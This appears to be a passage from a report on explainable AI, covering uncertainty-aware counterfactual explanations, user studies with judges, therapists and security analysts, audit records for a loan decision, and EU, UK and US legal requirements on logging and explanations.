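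*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) describes an extension that looks specifically for changes that reduce epistemic uncertainty. If the software finds no such change, calibrated-explanations' *Ensured Explanations Playbook* interprets the case as a "novel scenario" and recommends deferring to an expert or flagging it for review. That is sensible, but the expert then gets a case that this type of explanation cannot help with.

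### How far past the threshold is far enough?

We can use the loan model's covariance matrix to calculate a confidence interval for any changed version of an applicant. The table keeps the debt ratio at 0.45 and varies the time in the job. Its last column estimates how many of the models that fit the lender's data about equally well would recommend refusal. This estimate assumes that the uncertainty in the log-odds is normally distributed.

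| Years in job | Predicted probability | 95% interval | Plausible models that would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (actual) | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.60 | 98% |
| 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.46 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.35 | 8% |
| 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.30 | 3% |

The refusal itself is fairly secure, but the counterfactual lies right at the threshold, so it is a coin toss.

To bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.30, the applicant would need about 5.1 years in the job. The standard error grows as the changed applicant moves away from the typical borrower, reaching 0.42 at 4.5 years and 0.47 at 5.1. A developer who assumed that it stays at 0.3 would wrongly get 4.5 years and an interval of 0.12 to 0.30.

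Whether this matters depends on what the underwriter does with the counterfactual. The current model recommends approval at 3.3 years, so the counterfactual describes it correctly. If the underwriter finds that the applicant really has been in the job for 3.3 years, the mean probability still determines the best decision, and at about 0.30 the lender is almost indifferent between approving and refusing. The interval matters much more if the underwriter tells the applicant to come back in 16 months, because the lender may have refitted the model by then, and the new one could easily recommend refusal.

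Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, let the user decide how far past the threshold to go. Their method, TRUST, solves

min over x′ of: d(x, x′), subject to |M(x′) − τ| ≤ ε

where M(x′) is the predicted probability of the desired outcome, τ is the target and ε is the tolerance, set at 0.1 in the experiments. The model is a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, which adds up votes from if-then rules whose conditions can vary at random.

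In one example, the model predicts that a breast cancer patient with nine positive lymph nodes will not survive five years. With a target of 0.50, the counterfactual has four nodes, and with a target of 0.85 it has two. An important rule for survival requires at most four nodes, but there is a 0.225 probability that the limit tightens to three, in which case the counterfactual with four nodes would fail the rule and the one with two would still pass. The counterfactuals show a doctor how strongly the prediction depends on the node count, but they are of little use as advice because patients cannot choose to have fewer positive nodes.

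Abeyrathna and colleagues tested targets of 0.50 and 0.85 on four small datasets, with ten cases from each. They measured stability by making 50 slightly altered copies of each counterfactual and counting how many kept the desired prediction. On a dataset of iris flowers, the higher target increased the average distance from 0.37 to 0.51 and stability from 22% to 93%. Oddly, on the breast cancer dataset, the higher target needed a smaller change (0.10 compared with 0.28). There, the search with a target of 0.50 returned cases with an average probability of 0.88, far outside the tolerance, so the search evidently doesn't always find what the user requested.

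Reaching a target probability is also different from having an interval that clears the threshold. For the loan applicant, a 0.85 probability of repayment requires about 5.1 years in the job, which happens to match the last row of the table. If the lender had nine times as many loans, and so one third of the standard error, the upper end of the interval would reach 0.30 at 3.8 years, but the 0.85 target would still require 5.1 years. Abeyrathna and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration would make their targets harder to interpret.

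### Uncertainty as the basis of the search

Sokol and colleagues go further and argue that developers should build counterfactual explanations on uncertainty from the start. Many methods use makeshift rules, such as staying close to past cases, to ensure that a changed case is realistic. They replace most of these rules with requirements on uncertainty. A plausible counterfactual should have low epistemic uncertainty, and one that clearly belongs to the desired class should have low aleatoric uncertainty. A counterfactual that will stay valid when the model changes should have low total uncertainty in the area around it.

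*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) had already linked counterfactuals to uncertainty by proving that a case that minimizes the usual training loss for the desired class also minimizes entropy. But a search for the smallest change that produces the desired class stops long before that point, so it needs separate requirements to keep entropy low.

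Sokol and colleagues compared two versions of their method with CLUE and three other methods on nine datasets, using ensembles of 20 neural networks. The version that relied only on uncertainty produced counterfactuals that belonged more clearly to the desired class, but it made larger changes to more inputs. Adding distance to the objective made the counterfactuals closer to the original cases, more stable, and competitive with those of the other methods overall. Uncertainty can therefore replace many of the makeshift rules, but the method still needs a measure of distance, which involves arbitrary choices.

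The approach also depends on the model being less certain about unfamiliar cases. Sokol and colleagues warn that linear models give confident predictions far from the threshold, even where there is no data. If the loan applicant had 30 years in the job, the predicted probability of default would be almost zero and the upper end of the 95% interval would be 0.0002, even though the lender might never have had such a borrower.

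### No tests with expert reviewers

The evaluations of Calibrated Explanations, TRUST and Sokol and colleagues' method used datasets, without human participants. In the other two studies, online workers and graduate students predicted a model's confidence or certainty but didn't have to decide whether to follow its advice. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future work.

We therefore don't know whether any of these explanations would help an underwriter reject more wrong recommendations without also rejecting more right ones. An expert might read "the model would be less confident if the applicant were a manager" as a reason to distrust the prediction, or as reassurance that the model takes occupation into account. Showing two intervals on one screen, one for the real applicant and one for the changed applicant, could also be confusing, since the nurse schedulers had trouble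 with a single shaded band. Sokol and colleagues expect uncertainty to make explanations harder to understand for people without technical training, and suggest showing the details only on request.

None of these experiments examined whether an explanation can help experts recognize when something they know, such as an applicant's savings, could reduce the uncertainty.

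## Do counterfactuals help expert reviewers?

Le and colleagues tested their counterfactual explanations of a confidence score only on lay people. Small studies have tested ordinary counterfactuals, which explain the recommendation itself, with judges, therapists and security analysts, and the results are mixed. Counterfactual methods are rarely tested with users of any kind. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Delaney and colleagues that only 7% of papers proposing such a method included a user test.

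### Eight judges and a familiar risk tool

For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges in two American states who had spent between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. All eight already worked with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that gives judges a recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

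The tool uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing a court date. A table drawn up by local officials then converts the scores into a recommendation. In the study, recommendations ran from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

With only nine inputs, the researchers could try every possible change to a single input and list those that would change the recommendation. One defendant had a recommendation of D, release with a meeting every two weeks. The judges' screen listed these changes:

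| Hypothetical change | New recommendation |
|---|---|
| One recent failure to appear in court, instead of two or more | B: one phone call a month |
| No earlier sentence of incarceration | C: one meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22, instead of 23 or older | E: electronic monitoring |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offense | F: no release |

The judges thought aloud as they reviewed fictional defendants based on real cases from Iowa. For each defendant, they chose a release condition while able to see the tool's recommendation. They then saw the counterfactuals and could change their decision.

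At first, all eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. One read the line about a single failure to appear and thought the defendant's record had changed. Another saw one box of changes that would lower the recommendation and a second box of changes that would raise it, and asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Hypothetical pending charges caused particular trouble because the judges wanted to know what the charge was.

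After the interviewers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the counterfactuals. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title. Another said the display would only leave them "more firmly convinced I was right".

Poor instructions probably weren't the main reason. The first four judges got only a description of the display, but the other four also got a live presentation on how they might use it. The presentation explained, for example, that a judge who considered one factor unimportant for a particular defendant could see what the tool would recommend if that factor were different. Nearly all of these judges could explain the display back to the researchers, but they still misread it when they reached the cases, and ignored it after being corrected.

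One judge could imagine a use for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation several steps, say from B to E, the judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and might reconsider. The judge might also use a counterfactual to decide what to ask about in court. If the recommendation depended on an old failure to appear, and the defendant had since been through treatment, the judge could give that failure less weight.

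A large jump is an ambiguous warning, though. Officials choose the cells of the table partly to reflect local policy and resources, so a small change in estimated risk can move a defendant from one cell to another. The judge's first reaction to the idea of a jump was to worry that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". A judge who acted on that worry might impose stricter conditions on a defendant because of facts that aren't true of that defendant.

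Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains the judges' reaction. Law students learn to ask whether a plaintiff would still have been injured if the defendant had acted more carefully. Such questions are about what someone did in the events that led to the case. The tool's counterfactuals alter a criminal history that nobody can change by the time of the hearing, to reveal something about the tool. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare judges with any other profession.

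It isn't clear that the judges were wrong to ignore the display. The defendants were invented, so there was no correct decision and no record to check. Several judges also said they relied mainly on the charge and the defendant's history, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. Explaining a recommendation is of little help to a judge who isn't using it. The misreading is more worrying since, as Yacoby and colleagues point out, detaining someone because of a hypothetical conviction would probably violate their right to due process.

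### Therapists assessing stroke patients

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. Seven therapists, averaging about 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged how fully the patients completed the movement and whether the patients compensated with other parts of the body, for instance by leaning. They gave their own assessment first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

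Everyone used two versions of the system. One showed a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three measurements that had influenced the AI most. The other added written counterfactuals to the same chart. For example, one counterfactual stated how much lower the shoulder and elbow measurements would have to be for the AI to change its rating from a full range of motion to a limited one. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding counterfactuals to another explanation.

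Each version came with eight cases, and the AI was wrong on five of them. The paper's abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is really the increase in correct decisions of all kinds, 29 out of 136. The detailed counts separate the two kinds of rejection:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
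| Wrong outputs rejected | +11 of 35 | +28 of 50 | +39 of 85 |
| Right outputs rejected | +6 of 21 | +4 of 30 | +10 of 51 |
| Correct decisions | +5 of 56 | +24 of 80 | +29 of 136 |

The therapists became more skeptical of the AI whether it was right or wrong. Their rejection rate rose by 31 percentage points for wrong outputs and by 29 points for right ones. This helped slightly because the AI was wrong in most of the cases. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would lead the therapists to catch about three more errors per 100 cases and reject about 26 more correct assessments. The students were more selective, but with so few people the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

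Another measure in the paper, the F1 score, suggests a smaller effect. When the AI was wrong, seeing its output lowered the therapists' score by 8.6 points (out of 100) with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. The students' score fell by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. That 4-point difference is hard to reconcile with 28 more rejections out of 50. The students' assessments may already have differed between the two versions before they saw the AI's. Even with counterfactuals, both groups did worse after seeing wrong advice than they had on their own.

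Average trust was 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5% of the cases. But they had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors. In ordinary testing, the model's F1 score was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation, so a therapist with a trust rating of 45 might well be too suspicious of it in daily use. Therapists also spent longer on each case with counterfactuals, an average of 70 seconds compared with 49 without.

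### Security analysts sorting alerts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They had to classify each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive, and saw four alerts with each type of explanation:

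- a bar showing the AI's confidence
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, such as a statement that the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats, sometimes with sliders for trying other values
- a hybrid of the confidence bar and an optional written rationale, with no counterfactual

| | Confidence bar | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
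|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgment | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactuals than with either the confidence bar or the rationale alone. One described counterfactuals as "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model". But participants also had the highest workload and took the longest when they used counterfactuals.

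Reviewers did at least as well with the hybrid, which had no counterfactual, as with counterfactuals (the difference in accuracy was not significant). Counterfactuals may help, but something else on the screen could help as much for less effort. Every alert came with some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactuals are better than a recommendation alone. With 24 people reviewing four alerts each, the 13-point advantage over the confidence bar amounts to about a dozen decisions.

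Rajhans doesn't report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations or rejected right ones, and the figures combine analysts with students. Rajhans calls the trust scores "trust calibration", but a higher score only means more trust. The results are therefore encouraging about accuracy but don't directly show whether participants relied on the AI appropriately.

### Single values, ranges and several alternatives

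Lay people don't have an underwriter's knowledge or duties, so experiments with them provide little evidence about how experts would decide. These experiments are more useful for comparing ways to present the same information.

The clearest result favors ranges over single values. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann et al., 2024) showed 252 online participants a series of rejected loan applications. Half saw a single counterfactual with an exact value for each input, while the others saw a region with a range for each input. Participants then answered 12 questions about which changes would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which input was closest to reversing an approval.

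People who saw regions answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. Part of this advantage comes from the extra information in a region. People with a region could judge a new application by checking whether each value was inside its range, while many of those with a single counterfactual had to guess whether the application was "close" enough.

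The same advantage could help an underwriter who corrects an input. Suppose the employer confirms that the loan applicant has been in the job for 4 years, and a recent statement puts the debt ratio at 0.46. Both values fall inside the box described earlier (3.5 to 4.5 years and 0.43 to 0.47), so the underwriter can see at once that the model would recommend approval. With only the single counterfactual of 3.3 years at a ratio of 0.45, the underwriter would have to guess whether the extra time makes up for the extra debt.

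VanNostrand and colleagues also compared a table, a written sentence and a set of number lines. The format had no significant effect on understanding, but people took an average of 6.0 minutes to answer the questions with number lines and 8.2 minutes with sentences.

The house price experiment by Röber and colleagues provides weaker support for ranges. They divided 236 people into four groups. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw the importance of each input, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. Participants first estimated a house's true price after seeing the AI's prediction. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. But the three types of explanation did not differ significantly, so the paper's claim that its results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges is too strong.

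When participants later had to predict the AI's output without seeing it, no group did better than the others. The people who had seen ranges evidently hadn't learned much about how the model worked. But they let the AI make the estimate more often than people without explanations did, when they could see all the facts about the house. Since people generally made larger errors than the AI, relying on it more was sensible on average. The experiment doesn't show whether they could tell which predictions were wrong.

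*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) examines wrong predictions more closely in its recidivism experiment. The 559 participants, all online workers, each rated the risk that each of 30 real defendants would commit another crime before trial. Some saw only the model's risk score, while others also saw an explanation. One group's explanation consisted of three varied counterfactuals that could change any of the model's six inputs. Another group's counterfactuals could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

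No explanation improved overall accuracy compared with the score alone. But when the model's score was wrong, only the group with varied counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw just the score. It was also the only group whose opinions of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. This is some evidence that varied counterfactuals help people notice mistakes. However, it comes from one of four explanations tested, and the lack of an overall gain suggests that any benefit on wrong scores was small or was offset by lower accuracy on right ones.

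Participants complained that some of the counterfactuals involved extreme differences in age or unrelated crimes. The software had looked for variety instead of the smallest change. One person ignored the counterfactuals because they showed what would have changed the algorithm's decision but gave no reasons for the one it had made. Another lowered the risk rating whenever a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score, even though the model had already taken the defendant's age into account.

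### Checking an input or finding a reason to agree

The results with experts make more sense if counterfactuals help mainly by pointing reviewers to something they can check. The analysts could compare the statement about the threat list with the alert, and the therapists could look at the patient's shoulder and elbow in the video. The judges had only a fixed profile and could not question anyone. The one judge who saw a practical use for counterfactuals was thinking of a hearing, where lawyers could supply more information. This explanation fits the results, but the three studies also differed in their tasks, displays and measures.

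A loan underwriter can ask the employer how long the applicant has been in the job. A counterfactual based on a credit score would be harder to use if the underwriter couldn't see how the credit bureau calculated the score.

A reviewer seems to have less need than an applicant for a counterfactual that the person could act on. The therapists' example described a patient who moved less well, which is useless as advice but could still direct attention to the right joint. Applicants do need changes they can make, but even for them a counterfactual can be a poor guide. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as career counselors for students whose internship applications had failed. The participants chose courses for the students to take before reapplying, using either a counterfactual or a list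 of the factors that had counted most.

Both explanations led to similar rates of success. But the algorithm had no data on the course timetable, and when the timetable made the suggested courses slow to complete, participants with counterfactuals chose plans that took longer. Many concentrated on meeting the stated target and gave less thought to speed. Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate but didn't remove the delay. An underwriter could make a similar mistake by concentrating on job length and overlooking the applicant's savings.

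A profession's rules also affect whether hypotheticals seem relevant. The judges thought their duty was to decide about the actual defendant, whereas an underwriter is more used to asking what would happen if the loan were smaller or the applicant repaid another debt first. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask about a specific change, perhaps after hearing why a defendant missed a court date. Designers could also replace the hypothetical with a fact about the real case. "This recommendation depends on the two recorded failures to appear" gives a judge much of the same information, but none of these studies tested that wording.

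The hardest question is whether an explanation leads reviewers to check the AI or just gives them another reason to agree with it. An experiment with citations, a different kind of explanation, shows how large the second effect can be. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. When the physicians were wrong at first and the advice was right, they adopted it 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one.

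Counterfactuals could have this effect too. The house price participants who saw ranges relied on the AI more, and one judge became surer of a decision without learning anything new about the defendant. The therapists, by contrast, rejected more advice of both kinds. Neither change is an improvement in itself.

Favorable ratings don't establish that counterfactuals help expert reviewers either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on clinicians' views, finds the most consistently positive results for counterfactuals and other explanations based on examples. Its strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people that measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. That experiment appears to be the one in *GANterfactual*, whose hypotheses concern people without medical expertise.

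Explanations that argue against the AI's recommendation prompt reviewers more directly to check it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing them only when users' trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it made highly trusting users do worse than with none. Users may pay less attention to the explanations once they expect them, which is a risk for any lender that puts a counterfactual on every application.

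## What should the record contain, and what does the law require?

A lender can't tell whether its underwriters still read the counterfactuals unless its software logs which ones they open. An auditor, who might be a colleague from another department, a regulator or a court's expert, needs that log too. Auditors usually arrive months after the decision, when the underwriter has forgotten the case and the lender may have replaced the model.

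### Why a stored probability is not enough

Suppose the file on the loan applicant says only "0.45, refused". An auditor can't tell from this whether the underwriter followed the system's advice. If the threshold that day was 0.30, the system recommended refusal, but if it was 0.50, the system recommended approval and the underwriter overrode it. The auditor also can't tell which facts the model used, because an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.20 and a new job would also score 0.45.

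Rounding can hide which side of the threshold a score fell on. The system recommends refusal at 0.3015 and approval at 0.2994, but a file that keeps two decimals shows 0.30 for both.

A dispute in Austria shows how hard it can be to establish the facts later. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the assessment company later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check the accuracy of this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores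 from the six months before and after hers. A complete record from the day of the assessment could have settled much of this.

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, distinguish between information that developers disclose, which an auditor has to trust, and evidence from access to the system, which lets the auditor run tests and check those disclosures. A good record lets an auditor run such tests and checks on a single past decision.

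### A sample record for one loan

In this invented record, the lender has changed its screen so that underwriters enter a first judgement before they see the recommendation. The underwriter opened the counterfactual about job length, called the employer, and learned that the application form had recorded only the applicant's time in their current position.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
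|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Debt ratio 0.45; 2 years in job; source: application form | Whether the model used the right facts |
| Model version | Loan model 2.3, with coefficients and covariance matrix | Which formula produced the result |
| Data versions | Training loans up to December 2025; no separate calibration data | Whether the data were suitable and recent |
| Predicted probability | 0.4502 | Whether a rerun gives the same number |
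| Uncertainty interval | 0.3126 to 0.5958; standard-error method; 95% | How precise the estimate was, and in what sense |
| Threshold and recommendation | 0.30; refuse | Whether the recommendation followed the lender's policy |
| Counterfactual | 3.3 years in job, same debt: 0.2994, approve | What would have changed the recommendation |
| Search settings | Absolute changes divided by MAD (0.10 and 2 years); steps of 0.01 and 0.1 years; no inputs fixed | Why the software chose this change |
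| Random seeds | None used | Whether a rerun should match exactly |
| Screen | Layout 7: "refuse" and 0.45 visible; interval and counterfactual behind buttons | What the underwriter could see |
| Opened | Counterfactual, 10:06, for 14 seconds; interval not opened | What the underwriter chose to look at |
| First judgement | Refuse, 10:03, before the recommendation appeared | Whether the advice could have changed the decision |
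| Final decision | Approve, 10:31, with the underwriter's name | Who decided, and whether they had the authority |
| Reason for override | Employer confirmed 5 years; call note attached; rerun gives 0.15 | Whether the override had a factual basis |

An auditor can recompute the probability and interval exactly from the inputs and the model version, apply the threshold to get the recommendation, and use the search settings to repeat the search for the counterfactual. An exact match shows that the record is genuine, but not that the interval or counterfactual was reliable. Nobody can recompute what was on the screen, what the underwriter opened or what they thought at 10:03, so the software has to record these at the time.

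The lender should never overwrite the original inputs. If it replaced the 2 years with 5, a rerun would give 0.15 and a recommendation to approve. The underwriter would then appear to have agreed with the system, and the file would no longer show the error or that anyone had found it.

Some methods need more fields than this one. A small change in the calibration cases can substantially change a Venn-Abers interval. In the earlier example with six past loans, a new applicant with a score of 0.65 got an interval of 0.33 to 1. Adding one repaid loan with a score of 0.68 changes the interval to 0.25 to 0.50 for the same model and applicant. The record should identify the calibration set the system used and leave the confidence level blank, since these intervals have none. For bootstrap intervals and counterfactual searches that start from random points, the record should also include the seeds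 and the software version.

### Recording what the reviewer saw and did

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, distinguishes evidence that a review took place from evidence of what it involved. It asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a high-confidence recommendation, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed and which version of the model produced it. Similarly, the privacy association IAPP considers an organizational chart, which some organizations offer as proof of oversight, weaker evidence than a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

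Rajhans, whose experiment with security analysts logged clicks and viewing times, recommends recording which explanations a reviewer viewed before acting, and calls explanations "evidence of due diligence". A viewing log is weak evidence, because it can show that the counterfactual was open for 14 seconds but not that the underwriter read or understood it. The call to the employer is much better evidence of a real check, and it is in the record only because the underwriter wrote it down.

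Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the recommendation takes time and may affect their decision, so the lender could do it in a random tenth of cases. With 10,000 applications a year, that would give 1,000 pairs of first and final judgements, enough to see how often the recommendation changes reviewers' minds. It is harder to find out whether those changes are for the better, because the lender can't observe whether applicants it refused would have repaid.

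### The EU AI Act

The laws and official guidance described here require logs, usable information, human oversight or reasons. None of them requires an uncertainty interval or a counterfactual, but these two displays can help meet some of the requirements.

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, these include systems used for creditworthiness assessment, recruitment and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it. A lender that builds and uses its own loan model is both a provider and a deployer.

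The European Commission's website carries the text of *Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*, while the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces Article 19. For a new loan model, the main duties are:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log relevant events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions on accuracy, limitations and interpreting the output | 2 December 2027 |
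| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent reviewers, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and tell applicants about its use | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

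The first five dates were originally 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Its list of minimum contents, which includes the times of each use and the people who verified the results, applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A lender therefore has to work out what a traceable loan decision requires. Article 12 does not mention most of the fields in the sample record.

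Article 13 comes closer to requiring explanations. The provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". They must also state the accuracy that deployers can expect from the system as a whole, not an interval for one applicant. Article 14 requires a design that enables reviewers to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available, and to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An interval or a counterfactual could be such a tool, although the risk of misreading, as when hospital staff misread a shaded band, would be a reason to test it first. The article doesn't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors.

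The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a loan, since a borrower may stop paying in the third year, long after the lender could have deleted the log. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which suggests that lenders should keep logs for longer, and banks must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. But these duties cover only logs that the system generates automatically. An underwriter's note of a phone call may not be covered, even though it is the best evidence in the sample record.

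Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is uncertain for now because it depends on which systems are high-risk, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them. The EU also exempted high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. As worded, the exemption covers the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so if a private lender uses an old, unchanged model to help it refuse an applicant, the applicant may have no claim under Article 86.

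### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them.

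The court then said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result", which is close to a counterfactual. For the loan applicant, the lender could say that 3.3 years in the job, with the same debt, would have led to approval. A curve of the probability against job length or a table of several alternatives would also fit the wording. Because the judgment uses the word "could" and leaves the assessment to the national court, a lender may explain a decision with counterfactuals or choose another explanation that is clear enough.

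Companies can't cite trade secrets to refuse all explanation. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same case therefore calls for both a short explanation for the applicant and a full record, including the formula, for an official who needs to verify it. According to the judgment, people can also use their general right of access to check whether the data about them are correct, which is another reason to store the inputs as received.

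The judgment concerns fully automated decisions, whereas the lender has an underwriter. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender that wants to show that its underwriters really decide needs evidence that they examine cases and sometimes disagree with the system. If the underwriters accepted every recommendation in the log, that would suggest that they don't really decide, though it could also mean that the model is good.

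If an underwriter does decide, Article 86 matters more because it covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person makes them. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues that the court's reading of the GDPR should also determine what counts as a meaningful explanation under Article 86. BEUC wants official guidelines to confirm this. The argument is reasonable because the two rights are so similar, but it is a campaigning position and not a ruling.

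### Guidance in the UK

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It covers both fully automated decisions and decisions that people make with the help of AI. It includes counterfactuals among the techniques organizations can use, but it is non-binding guidance, so it doesn't oblige a lender to provide them.

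Under the regulator's separate guidance on AI and data protection, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put a similar test into law, based on whether there was meaningful human involvement. The first judgement, the call note and the reason for the override would all help a lender show such involvement.

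### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a consumer to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of employment" could be a sufficient reason without any mention of 3.3 years.

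A counterfactual can even point to the wrong reason. The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing reasons, but it allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and find where the applicant's score falls furthest short. Suppose these people have an average debt ratio of 0.30 and 2.1 years in the job. The loan applicant's extra debt adds 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 to the log-odds of default, while the shorter time in the job adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Debt is therefore the principal reason, although the smallest change that would reverse the decision is to time in the job. A lender that copied the counterfactual into its refusal letter would leave out the applicant's debt.

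The stated reasons must also be the ones the lender actually used. If an underwriter refuses someone because of a fact outside the model, the letter has to include that reason, so the underwriter has to record it. Lenders have to keep records of most consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision.

### What detailed records cost

For a simple model, a text record like the sample takes a few kilobytes, so 100,000 of them fit in a gigabyte. Bootstrap intervals can require far more storage. A thousand refitted copies of a neural network with 100 million weights would take about 400 gigabytes, at four bytes per weight, and the lender would need a new set for every version of the model. The lender could save most of that space by keeping only the seeds and the training data, but the auditor would then have to repeat a thousand training runs to check one interval.

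Privacy is a more serious concern, since a lender that keeps its training data for auditors also keeps the personal details of thousands of other borrowers. The lender can often keep less. To recompute the loan model's interval, an auditor needs only three coefficients and the six distinct numbers in the covariance matrix. For a Venn-Abers interval, the auditor needs the scores and outcomes of past cases but not the borrowers' names or incomes. Auditors need the raw data only to check how the developer built the model, so the lender could store them separately, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date. Data protection law can also override the AI Act's six-month minimum.

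A log of every click and pause could help an auditor see whether underwriters read the displays, but a manager could also use it to rank them by speed. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, though it doesn't limit what employers log.

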